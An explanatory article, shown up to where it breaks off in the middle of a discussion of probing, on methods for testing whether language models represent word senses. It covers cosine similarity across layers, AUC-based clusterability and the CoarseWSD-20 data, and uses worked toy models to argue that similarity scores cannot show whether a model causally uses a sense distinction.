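# Testing whether language models represent word senses: nonce-token perturbation and cosine similarity

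## Word senses, and what it means for a model to represent them

Many words have more than one meaning, and linguists call each meaning a word sense. "Square", for example, can mean a four-sided shape, an open space in a town or the product of a whole number with itself. People usually work out the intended sense from the surrounding words. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text, also cope with such words, and researchers want to know whether they do so by representing each sense separately. One test compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes for a word in different sentences. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) introduced a newer test, also called perturbation, which trains a model to replace the word in a single sentence and measures how far the change spreads to other sentences.

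The senses of a word can be related or unrelated. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share a form. Mole the burrowing animal and mole the Mexican sauce are homonyms, since the first name is Germanic, the second comes from Nahuatl, and their shared spelling is an accident. In polysemy the meanings are related, as with mole the animal and mole the spy, who also works out of sight. "Square" is mostly polysemous, since a town square is often roughly square and a square number of dots fills a square grid. The border between homonymy and polysemy is blurred, as "duck" shows. The bird and its meat are plainly related, but the bird also got its name from its habit of ducking under water, a link that few speakers now notice. Computational work often ignores the distinction and uses "polysemy" for any word with several senses, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) does. The distinction matters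 here because a model that treats the town square as closer to the shape than to a company called Square has arguably got something right, and a test that only checks whether two senses are the same gives no credit for it.

A word doesn't have a fixed number of senses. WordNet, a lexical database used in most research on English word senses, lists eight for the noun "star", and two of them differ only in whether the star is visible from Earth at night.

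### How a model processes an ambiguous word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word may be several. Each vocabulary entry has one vector, and that vector is the same wherever the token occurs. Older systems such as word2vec stopped there, so "bank" had a single vector for the lender, the riverside and everything else. On an analysis by Arora and collaborators that *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* describes, such a vector is roughly an average of hypothetical sense vectors, weighted by how frequent each sense is:

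v(bank) ≈ p₁ · v(finance) + p₂ · v(river) + p₃ · v(seat), with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

Current models pass the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from other tokens in the text. RoBERTa-base, which researchers often use for this kind of work, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. The vector for a word in a particular sentence, at a particular layer, is its contextual embedding. To identify a model's vector for *square*, one must therefore name the sentence and the layer. For the same reason, a difference between two vectors is not in itself evidence of two senses. As Navigli (2026) points out in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, a survey of the field, two uses of "shot" in the same sense also get different embeddings, though one expects them to lie closer together than uses in different senses.

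The type of model determines which other tokens a layer can draw on. A masked language model learns to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. An autoregressive model, the type behind the familiar chatbots, learns to predict each token from the text before it. In "A duck quacks", an autoregressive model computes its vector for "duck" without access to "quacks", the one word that shows which sense is meant. For this reason, Rozner and Shain test word senses only on masked models. The limitation is only partial, because earlier text often indicates the sense. *ICA Lens* (2026), a study that breaks a model's vectors into interpretable components, followed "bank" through a short story containing both "waiting in line to deposit a check" and "sitting on the grassy bank", and found that the model could begin to distinguish the senses from the preceding words alone.

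### What models can do when asked

Current models do well on direct questions about word meaning. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sentence, a word in it and the word's WordNet definitions, and asked for the definition that fits. For "building" in "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking", the options included a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, and the occupants of a building. GPT-4o scored 83.2 out of 100 when the prompt included a few solved examples, about the same as ConSeC, a system built for the task, which scored 83.0. When GPT-4o and an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, could explain the word freely, an expert rated up to 98% of the explanations as good.

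Newer models score well above those results. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had lexicographers correct the answer key and found that the leading models scored near 95%, with the best at 95.6%. Much of the remaining error comes from problems with the dictionary. The three lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items (a kappa of 0.537, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and both their agreement and the models' accuracy rose when the senses were coarser. Navigli, whose evidence comes from somewhat older models, finds that models still struggle with rare senses and tend to choose the common one instead.

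High scores of this kind don't show whether a model represents word senses internally. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) notes that behavioural studies check whether an output is correct, not how the model's internal representations are organised. A model could choose the right definition of "building" because its vectors for the noun fall into distinct groups. It could also choose the same definition by matching "cracking" and "above my head" against the words "roof" and "walls" in the definition, even if nothing inside it corresponds to a sense of "building".

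### Separable, decodable, used

"The model represents word senses" can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them.

On one reading, a model represents a word's senses if they are separable, meaning that the word's embeddings in two sentences are more similar when the sense is the same than when it differs. This claim is about the model's existing embeddings, compared using some similarity measure, without further training.

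Representing senses can also mean that they are decodable, so that a classifier trained on labelled embeddings can predict the sense in new sentences. Separable senses are normally decodable, because a new sentence can be given the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, but decodable senses need not be separable. Suppose an embedding of "square" has only two numbers. The first is 10 in past-tense sentences and −10 in present-tense ones, and the second is 1 for the shape and −1 for the town space. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, runs from −1 to 1. Two past-tense sentences with different senses score 0.98, while two sentences with the same sense but different tenses score −0.98. Cosine similarity therefore groups the vectors by tense, even though a classifier could always predict the sense from the second number.

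The most demanding reading is that the model uses the distinction. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts concepts of representation along similar lines. Under the loosest concept, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. A stricter one also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processing could use, and linear decodability is the usual test of format. The third requires the state to have a causal role. A state can carry relevant information in an easily decodable form and still go unused. The paper does not rank the concepts, since each serves different research. But evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another, which is a mistake whichever concept one prefers.

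A model causally uses a sense distinction if changing that internal distinction, and nothing else, changes its output as the sense would predict. For example, in "They met in the square, next to the ___", switching the model's internal state from the town-square sense to the shape sense, with all else unchanged, should make "fountain" less probable and "triangle" more probable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates why the change in output must fit the sense. A street map of Toronto can guide someone through the city or soak up spilled milk, but what it shows about the streets matters only in the first case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. For word senses, this would mean that a model in the town-square state while processing a geometry problem should make the mistakes that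 this confusion predicts.

### The test sentences: CoarseWSD-20

Testing any of these claims requires sentences in which the word's sense is known. Rozner and Shain took theirs from CoarseWSD-20, a dataset that Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020) built for *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*. It covers 53 senses of 20 English nouns, including "apple", "bank", "crane", "mole", "spring" and "square". Eleven of the nouns have two senses, six have three, "seal" and "square" have four, and "mole" has five. The four senses of "square" are the shape, the company, the town square and the square number.

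Two computational linguists chose the words and the list of senses, but the labels on individual sentences come from Wikipedia's links. If an editor linked "square" to the article on town squares, the sentence counts as an example of that sense. Rozner and Shain are therefore only partly right to describe the senses as labelled by expert annotators. Loureiro and colleagues then removed duplicates and noisy sentences, partly by hand, and checked 1,000 sentences with four fluent English speakers. For 18 of the words, the speakers chose the listed sense at least 96% of the time. "Bass" (90%) and "club" (86%) were harder, probably because their senses are more similar (a bass guitar and a double bass, a club and a nightclub).

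The dataset is easy by design, and recent models do well on it. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the sentences with the list of senses and let them reason before answering. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 97%. Many of the contrasts are between an ordinary noun and a name, such as apple the fruit and Apple the computer company, or seal the marine mammal and Seal the singer. All the text is in lower case, which at least removes the capital letter as a clue.

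More worryingly, a classifier can do well on this task without contextual embeddings. Loureiro and colleagues trained FastText, a simple classifier that represents a sentence by averaging fixed vectors. With vectors learned beforehand from web text, it found the right sense 93.8% of the time, averaged over the 20 words. Always guessing the most common sense gives 66.5%. BERT-Large, a masked model, reached 95.8% when each test sentence was assigned the sense whose average contextual embedding was nearest. The gap widens when rare senses count as much as common ones (84.9% for FastText and 96.4% for BERT-Large), so contextual embeddings contribute something. Still, the general vocabulary of these sentences is usually enough to identify the sense. A model's vectors for "apple" could therefore fall into two groups because one set of sentences is about software and the other about orchards, and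 the grouping alone would not show whether the vectors represent word sense or topic.

Some senses also have far more sentences than others. "Pitcher" has 9,209 sentences about baseball players and 31 about jugs. Rozner and Shain therefore sampled up to 100 sentences per word, balanced across its senses as evenly as the data allowed, which gave them 1,606 sentences out of a possible 2,000.

### Clusterability

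Both methods produce a score for each pair of sentences that share a word, and a higher score should mean that the two uses are more alike. The scores are on different scales, so comparing the methods requires a measure that depends only on order. Rozner and Shain use one they call clusterability: the probability that a same-sense pair, picked at random, scores higher than a different-sense pair, also picked at random. In symbols, with s⁺ for the score of a same-sense pair and s⁻ for that of a different-sense pair,

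AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-sense pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-sense pair. The curve plots the share of same-sense pairs that score above a threshold against the share of different-sense pairs that do, as the threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means that every same-sense pair outscores every different-sense pair, and 0.5 is chance.

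Take four sentences with "square". In A and B it is the shape, in C and D the town space. That gives six pairs:

| Pair | Senses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | 0.9 |
| C and D | same | 0.6 |
| B and C | different | 0.7 |
| A and C | different | 0.4 |
| A and D | different | 0.3 |
| B and D | different | 0.2 |

Comparing each of the two same-sense pairs with each of the four different-sense pairs gives eight comparisons. The same-sense score of 0.9 is higher than all four different-sense scores. The same-sense score of 0.6 is higher than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7. The same-sense score is therefore higher in seven of the eight comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

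The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all six scores or raising 0.6 to 0.69 would leave it at 0.875, but raising 0.6 to 0.71 would take it to 1. Computing it also requires no clustering algorithm and no choice of how many clusters to look for. However, it fails to detect anything that similarity fails to detect. For example, the artificial embeddings that grouped by tense, with one sentence for each combination of tense and sense, have an AUC of exactly 0.5, although the sense can be decoded from them perfectly.

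If a sample has 25 sentences for the shape and 13 for the square number, it yields 300 same-sense pairs for the shape and 78 for the number, so without reweighting the result would mostly reflect the shape. Rozner and Shain therefore weight the pairs so that each subclass counts equally within the same-sense pairs and within the different-sense pairs. They compute the AUC for each word separately, then average over the 20 words.

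## Measuring senses by cosine similarity, layer by layer

The older of the two tests compares a word's contextual embeddings directly. To compare "square" in two sentences, a researcher runs each sentence through the model separately and in full. The word stays visible, even in a masked language model. The researcher then picks a layer and reads off the vector at the position of "square". If the word takes up several tokens, most studies average the tokens' vectors into one. That leaves two vectors, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

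cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. Repeating this at every layer of a 12-layer model gives 12 scores for the same pair of sentences. Some papers use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the cosine.

Because the word is visible to the model, part of the similarity score could come from its spelling alone. Wang and Zhang (2022) checked this in *Lost in Context?* by hiding the word. In BERT's last layer, the average similarity between uses of a word in the same sense fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, which suggests that most of the similarity comes from the surrounding words. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because every hidden word is replaced by the same placeholder token, which alone makes the vectors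 more alike.

### Pairs and centroids

Researchers use these cosines either to compare pairs of occurrences, as in the AUC, or to find which sense's centroid, the average of its labelled embeddings, is closest to a new occurrence. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose the embeddings of "square" at some layer have only two numbers. In sentences A and B, the word means the shape, and its embeddings are (5, 0) and (4, 3). In sentences C and D, it means an open space in a town, and its embeddings are (3, 4) and (0, 5). Every vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25.

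| Pair | Senses | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | 0.80 |
| C and D | same | 0.80 |
| B and C | different | 0.96 |
| A and C | different | 0.60 |
| B and D | different | 0.60 |
| A and D | different | 0.00 |

Each same-sense pair has a higher cosine than three of the four different-sense pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The centroids are (4.5, 1.5) for the shape and (1.5, 4.5) for the town space, and each of the four sentences is closest to the centroid for its own sense. If we add a fifth sentence about the shape, with the embedding (5, 4), its cosine is 0.97 with C, a town sentence, but only 0.78 with A, a shape sentence. Its cosine is 0.94 with the shape centroid and 0.84 with the town centroid, so the centroid method still classifies it correctly.

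Averaging cancels much of the variation specific to individual sentences, which is why centroids can give a perfect result when pairwise comparisons give a mediocre one. But the method needs labelled examples, and it is a simple classifier, so a high score shows only that a simple rule can decode the senses. This is a weaker claim than saying that uses of the same sense are generally more alike than uses of different senses. Chance accuracy also depends on the number of senses (50% for two, 25% for four), whereas chance AUC is always 0.5, so a centroid accuracy of 90% is not equivalent to an AUC of 0.90.

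Centroids can also be used to measure how far apart two senses are. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, had students arrange the senses of 32 English words on a screen, with related senses close together. They compared these arrangements with the cosines between BERT's sense centroids. The rank correlation was 0.565, against 0.06 for random arrangements. Homonymous senses, such as bat the mammal and bat the sports equipment, were further apart in BERT than polysemous ones, such as chicken the animal and chicken the meat.

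Nair and colleagues also trained a classifier on the embeddings and counted how often it confused one sense with another. On the 20 words that had enough examples, confusion predicted the students' relatedness judgements better than cosine did, with a correlation of 0.649 against 0.518. Unlike cosine, a classifier can learn to give more weight to the dimensions that matter for a particular word. The study summed BERT's last four layers, so it couldn't show at which layer the senses become distinct.

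### Which layer separates senses best

In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) compared the individual layers of five released 12-layer models: two versions of BERT (one ignores capital letters), RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 were trained on replaced token detection, in which a second model replaces some words in a text and the main model has to detect the replacements.

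The test sentences came from SemCor and the Oxford Dictionary of English (ODE). SemCor is a collection of ordinary texts from the 1960s in which annotators marked about 226,000 words with their WordNet senses. The ODE supplied about 785,000 example sentences, each illustrating one of its definitions. Teglia and colleagues dropped words with only one sense and senses with fewer than K examples, where K was 5 or 10. They built a centroid for each sense from 80% of the sentences, then assigned each word in the remaining 20% to the nearest centroid among its own senses. The models received no further training.

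These are the results for K = 5, as F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) out of 100, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model | ODE, layer 1 | ODE, best | ODE, layer 12 | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best | SemCor, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | 71.25 | 88.68 (11) | 88.60 | 46.68 | 69.21 (10) | 67.92 |
| BERT, cased | 65.49 | 88.10 (11) | 87.54 | 41.75 | 69.70 (10) | 68.09 |
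| RoBERTa | 69.88 | 87.66 (11) | 86.51 | 49.11 | 69.70 (10) | 65.59 |
| ELECTRA | 69.31 | 86.57 (5) | 82.20 | 48.22 | 70.20 (9) | 66.98 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 72.77 | 90.46 (7) | 75.94 | 49.03 | 71.05 (7 and 8) | 55.15 |

All five models improve steeply over the first few layers. BERT and RoBERTa then keep improving slowly until layer 10 or 11. DeBERTa-v3 is the best of the five, but only at its middle layers. On ODE it reaches 90.46 at layer 7 and falls to 75.94 at layer 12, so testing only the last layer, a common choice, would rank it last.

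Teglia and colleagues group the peaks by training task. Masked models peak late, and replaced-token models peak earlier. I would put more weight on the size of the differences than on the exact peaks, since some of the curves are nearly flat. ELECTRA peaks at layer 5 on ODE and layer 9 on SemCor, but its ODE scores from layer 5 to layer 9 are all within one point of each other. The training task also doesn't fully explain DeBERTa's collapse, because ELECTRA was trained on the same task and loses 2 points on ODE between layers 11 and 12, while DeBERTa loses 11.

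Another experiment supports the claim that DeBERTa's middle layers already contain most of the information needed to distinguish word senses. Teglia and colleagues removed the five layers above layer 7, added a classifier on top of layer 7, and trained this shortened model to match words with dictionary definitions. It scored 79.5 on a standard disambiguation benchmark, the same as a version with all 12 layers.

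### Why the dictionary sentences are easier

The models score around 90 on ODE and around 70 on SemCor. Teglia and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap. The first is that WordNet divides words into more senses than ODE does, but the words in the study averaged nearly the same number (2.93 senses in ODE and 2.82 in SemCor). The second is that SemCor has few examples of rare senses, which would make their centroids poor. But with exactly five examples of every sense, DeBERTa's best scores were still 88.07 on ODE and 70.86 on SemCor.

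The remaining explanation is that dictionary examples illustrate their senses more clearly than ordinary text does. This is plausible, because someone who writes an example for a dictionary wants the sense to be obvious. To test it, Teglia and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between uses of a word in the same sense and between uses in different senses. At DeBERTa's layer 7, different-sense pairs averaged 0.18 on ODE and 0.48 on SemCor.

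Those numbers have another possible explanation. The number of senses in an inventory doesn't measure how fine its distinctions are. If ODE's three senses of a word are usually further apart in meaning than WordNet's three, different-sense pairs would also look less alike on ODE, however good the examples were. Separating the two explanations would require labelling the same sentences with both inventories.

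### When a bigger gap means worse separation

The same averages show how badly raw similarity can mislead. Here are DeBERTa's figures at three layers, with the cosines multiplied by 100:

| Dataset and layer | Same sense | Different sense | Gap | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE, layer 1 | 83.43 | 26.13 | 57.30 | 72.77 |
| ODE, layer 7 | 69.23 | 17.84 | 51.39 | 90.46 |
| ODE, layer 12 | 82.50 | 26.33 | 56.17 | 75.94 |
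| SemCor, layer 1 | 83.44 | 80.29 | 3.15 | 49.03 |
| SemCor, layer 7 | 60.91 | 48.08 | 12.83 | 71.05 |
| SemCor, layer 12 | 81.93 | 78.70 | 3.23 | 55.15 |

On SemCor, the gap between same-sense and different-sense similarity is widest at layer 7, where accuracy is also highest. On ODE, the gap is wider at layer 1 (about 57 points) than at layer 7 (about 51), even though layer 7 is almost 18 points more accurate. Same-sense similarity alone is an even worse guide to accuracy, because on both datasets it is highest at layers 1 and 12, where accuracy is lowest.

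A gap between averages doesn't show how much the scores overlap. Suppose that at one layer the same-sense pairs score 0.95 and 0.35 and the different-sense pairs score 0.40 and 0.10. The averages are 0.40 apart, but one same-sense pair ranks below a different-sense pair, so the AUC is 0.75. At another layer the same-sense pairs score 0.60 and 0.58 and the different-sense pairs score 0.50 and 0.48. The averages are only 0.10 apart, but the AUC is 1.

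The ODE figure of 26 for different senses in the first layer is hard to explain. At that layer a word's vector has taken in little of its context, so uses of the same word should resemble each other whatever the sense, as they do in SemCor (83 and 80). A layer that separated senses as widely as the ODE figure suggests should also be more than 73% accurate. Perhaps the ODE average covers a different set of pairs. Teglia and colleagues take the low values as a sign that ODE is easy and don't discuss why they are already low at layer 1. A problem with the ODE figures would weaken that explanation but wouldn't affect the accuracy scores, which don't depend on these averages.

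### Layer profiles in other studies

Other studies from 2024 to 2026 also find that the choice of layer matters, but they differ on which layer to choose. In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models. For English they used 100 homonyms with two senses each. GPT-4o wrote ten sentences for each sense, and linguists checked them. The researchers converted cosines to angles, subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words, and took the difference between the same-sense and different-sense averages. By this measure BERT (uncased) peaks at layer 7, compared with layers 10 to 11 in Teglia and colleagues' study, and DeBERTa-v3 peaks at layer 5, compared with layers 7 to 8. The GPT-2 models peak late, the two largest at their final layer. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the score rises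 quickly, peaks in the lower or middle layers and then declines.

These two studies use different sentences and senses, and homonyms are easier to tell apart than WordNet's finer senses. They also use different measures. Ma and colleagues' score is a gap between averages, which pointed to the wrong layers on ODE. These differences alone could explain why the studies disagree about BERT.

Even with the same model and sentences, the best layer can depend on what the cosines are used to predict. For *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) wrote 812 pairs of short sentences that mostly differed in one phrase, such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil). They ran the sentences through BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, and asked native speakers how related the two uses were. Cosines from layer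 6 best predicted whether the two uses had the same sense. Cosines from layer 12 best predicted the speakers' ratings, but only narrowly, explaining 36% of the variance compared with 35% at layer 7.

Cosine did not capture everything that people responded to in either case. The researchers' classification of each pair as same-sense or different-sense explained 61% of the variance in the ratings. The difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs is sharper in people's ratings than in BETO's cosines.

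This kind of test can work on autoregressive models if the clue comes before the word. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) used English pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" to test the Pythia models, which differ in size but share training data. Cosines from the best layer explained 15% of the variance in human relatedness ratings for the smallest model (14 million parameters) and 59.8% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, close to the human benchmark of 64%. The best layer was the third in the smallest model and the last in the 410-million-parameter model, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would have failed for the 410-million-parameter model.

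Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance between two uses of a word in different senses, such as the "bank" of a river and a "bank" that takes deposits. They found that the distance peaked in the middle layers of three autoregressive models. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the senses move apart and then partly come back together.

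That conclusion needs a comparison with same-sense pairs, because those might move in the same way. The study's closest comparison is a control for Llama, which compares a word such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The control's median distance was 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.19 in the late ones, compared with 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 for the ambiguous words. The differences are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.29, so the gap is largest in the early layers and no longer peaks in the middle. The control is imperfect, since the reordered sentences share all their words. But same-sense uses also drift apart in the middle layers of DeBERTa and return at the end, and Wang and Zhang saw a similar pattern in most of the models they tested. At least part of the middle peak therefore seems to be a general effect of context on vectors rather than anything specific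 to senses.

Scott and colleagues also found that the model's predictions for the two contexts differ most in the last layers, after the cosine distance has shrunk. This is one reason not to treat cosine distance as a measure of how much the distinction between senses affects the model's predictions.

With no agreed layer, researchers have to choose one, and the choice can inflate the score. Rozner and Shain report cosine results for the last layer and for the best layer, meaning whichever one turns out to separate the labelled senses best. They include the best-layer score as a deliberately generous comparison for their own method. It is generous because the highest of 12 or 24 noisy scores will tend to be a little too high, and because a researcher without sense labels could not find that layer. The last layer can understate cosine similarity's performance just as unfairly, as it does for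 DeBERTa. Choosing the layer on one set of words and reporting the score on another would avoid both problems.

### What ranking corrects and what it leaves

Cosine similarity also has known distortions that have little to do with meaning. The AUC removes only the distortions that leave the scores in the same order.

The best-known problem with cosine similarity is crowding. Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that a model's embeddings can lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have a high cosine. Wang and Zhang found that in GPT-2's last layer, uses of a word in the same sense had an average cosine of 0.99, while randomly chosen words had 0.97. For BERT the figures were 0.67 and 0.47. A cosine of 0.9 would therefore be high for BERT but well below the average for randomly chosen words in GPT-2.

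To see what ranking does about this, write each embedding as c + u, where c is a part that all embeddings share and u is the rest. If every u has the same length and is at right angles to c, then

cos(c + u₁, c + u₂) = (‖c‖² + ‖u‖² cos θ) / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

where θ is the angle between u₁ and u₂. With c of length 10 and u of length 1, a pair whose own parts have a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.999, and a pair with 0.1 scores 0.991. The scores are squeezed together, but a higher cos θ still gives a higher score, so the AUC doesn't change.

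The correction fails when the lengths vary. A same-sense pair whose u parts have length 3 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 107.2/109, or 0.983, which is below the 0.991 of the different-sense pair with length 1 and a cosine of 0.1. The different-sense pair therefore ranks higher, which lowers the AUC. Ma and colleagues subtract the average similarity of random words, which makes the numbers easier to read but can't correct the order, because it subtracts the same constant from every pair.

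A few dominant dimensions can do more damage. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a handful of "rogue" dimensions, with values much larger than the rest, can largely determine the cosine. If such a dimension has the same value in every sentence, it acts like the shared part c, and ranking the pairs mostly removes its effect. If it varies with something other than sense, it reorders the pairs. This happened in the earlier example, where tense swamped sense and the AUC was 0.5. Dividing each dimension by its typical size puts tense and sense on the same scale and raises the AUC to 0.75. Tense still counts as much as sense, though, because the rescaling doesn't depend on which dimension matters.

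Word frequency also affects cosine. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used 5,423 pairs of sentences that experts had labelled as using a word with the same or a different meaning. BERT's cosines were lower for more frequent words, even among pairs with the same label and after controlling for the word's number of senses. They then classified pairs as same-meaning if their cosine was above 0.8, the cut-off that had worked best on the training data. In the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, 25% were above the cut-off, but experts had labelled 54% as same-meaning. The likely reason is that the embeddings of frequent words are more spread out. Across nearly 40,000 words, the radius of the smallest sphere enclosing ten embeddings of a word had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

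Rozner and Shain compute a separate AUC for each word, which avoids most of this problem because it never compares a pair for "bank" with a pair for "mole". Pooling the pairs of all 20 words into one AUC would bring the problem back. The same effect might still occur within a word. If the vectors for the common sense of "pitcher" are more spread out than those for the rare sense, pairs in the common sense will have lower cosines, and some may fall below different-sense pairs. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues measured the frequency of words, not of senses.

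Ranking pairs by cosine similarity does not remove the effect of a word's position in the sentence. Wang and Zhang found that the first words of two sentences tend to have similar embeddings in BERT and several other models, regardless of meaning. On pairs labelled for same or different meaning, a cosine cut-off with BERT's last layer was right only 53.5% of the time when both words opened their sentences, compared with 67.9% for all other pairs. Putting the sentences in quotation marks, so that the word no longer came first, raised accuracy on the sentence-opening pairs to 61.9%. A pair of opening words in different senses can therefore outrank a same-sense pair from the middle of two sentences, which lowers the AUC. The bias could also raise the AUC if, for example, sentences about Apple the company begin with the name more often than sentences about the fruit begin with "apple", because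 position alone would make the company sentences look alike.

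## Why similarity cannot show that a model uses a sense

An AUC of 1 would show that a model's embeddings of "square" fall into groups that match the word's senses, but not that the model uses those groups. Rozner and Shain report cosine similarity only as a baseline for reference, because it can separate senses but doesn't establish that the separation has a causal role. The same objection would apply even to a flawless similarity measure, without the distortions of cosine.

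Researchers compute the similarity score from vectors they record at some layer, without altering anything in the model. The score therefore depends only on those vectors, while the model's output also depends on what later layers do with them. The same vectors could occur whether or not the later layers use the sense distinction. The score would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the model uses the distinction.

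A trained classifier, or probe, can't show that a model uses a sense either, because it works from the same recorded vectors as cosine similarity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining a model's internals, notes that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes.

The argument needs a proof that the same vectors are compatible with both kinds of later layer. We can prove this using models small enough to work out by hand.

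### Two toy models

Suppose a model's vector for "square" at some layer has two numbers. The first depends on the word's sense and the second on the sentence's tense.

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Shape, past tense | (3, 1) |
| Shape, present tense | (3, −1) |
| Town space, past tense | (−3, 1) |
| Town space, present tense | (−3, −1) |

Both same-sense pairs have a cosine of 0.8. Different-sense pairs have a cosine of −0.8 if they share a tense and −1 if they don't. Every same-sense pair therefore has a higher cosine than every different-sense pair, so the AUC is 1.

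Suppose the output layer uses only the second number, and predicts "was" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative. Deleting the first number or reversing its sign then changes none of the four predictions, although reversing the sign turns the vector for a shape sentence into the vector for a town sentence. Cosine similarity separates the senses perfectly even though the model does not use the difference between them.

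We can attach another output layer to the same four vectors. This one reads only the first number, and it makes "triangle" more likely when the number is positive and "fountain" more likely when it is negative. Every prediction now depends on the sense, but the AUC is still 1 because the vectors have not changed.

Dividing the first number by 30 and multiplying the second by 3 gives a case where the model uses the sense but cosine similarity doesn't separate the senses. The shape vectors become (0.1, 3) and (0.1, −3), and the town vectors become (−0.1, 3) and (−0.1, −3). If the output layer that uses the first number has a weight 30 times as large, it gives exactly the same probabilities for "triangle" and "fountain" as before. But the cosines now depend almost entirely on tense. Same-sense pairs score −0.998, and different-sense pairs score 0.998 if they share a tense and −1 if they don't.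 Each same-sense pair scores higher than two of the four different-sense pairs, so the AUC is 0.5.

The AUC is exactly 0.5 partly because there is only one sentence of each kind. With ten identical copies of each vector, it would be 0.74, because a pair that matches in both sense and tense has a cosine of 1, while a pair that matches only in tense has a cosine of 0.998. But real sentences differ in many other ways, and any variation that shifts the cosines by much more than this 0.002 difference brings the AUC back to about 0.5.

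The four combinations, with one sentence of each kind, are:

| Vectors | The output reads | Does it use the sense? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (±3, ±1) | the tense | no | 1 |
| (±3, ±1) | the sense | yes | 1 |
| (±0.1, ±3) | the sense | yes | 0.5 |
| (±0.1, ±3) | the tense | no | 0.5 |

A better similarity measure wouldn't help. Putting sense and tense on the same scale gives an AUC of 0.75 in all four rows.

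The rescaling trick also works well beyond this example. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights that turn an input x into the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the states in the middle but not the output. They prove that networks computing the same function can have very different similarities between their internal states, and that networks with the same internal states can compute different functions. The internal states of networks with nonlinear units can also be changed without affecting the output. For example, one can add units that respond to the input but have outgoing weights of zero. The sense coordinate in the table's first row is effectively such a unit. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits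 and then rearranged its internal states for 1,024 images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted digits stayed the same across the whole training set.

### Decodable properties that a network doesn't need

These constructions show what is possible, but only empirical evidence can show whether ordinary training produces anything like them. Most of the existing evidence concerns properties other than word sense.

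In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Comparison models saw an equal number of ordinary pairs. The researchers trained probes to detect tense from the models' sentence vectors. Across four designs, the probes were right 78% to 83% of the time on the past-only models and 80% to 83% on the comparison models; guessing would give 50%. Tests with singular and plural subjects and objects gave similar results.

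Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, again with little difference between the two groups. In an artificial version of the task, the models only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller vectors kept less of this information.

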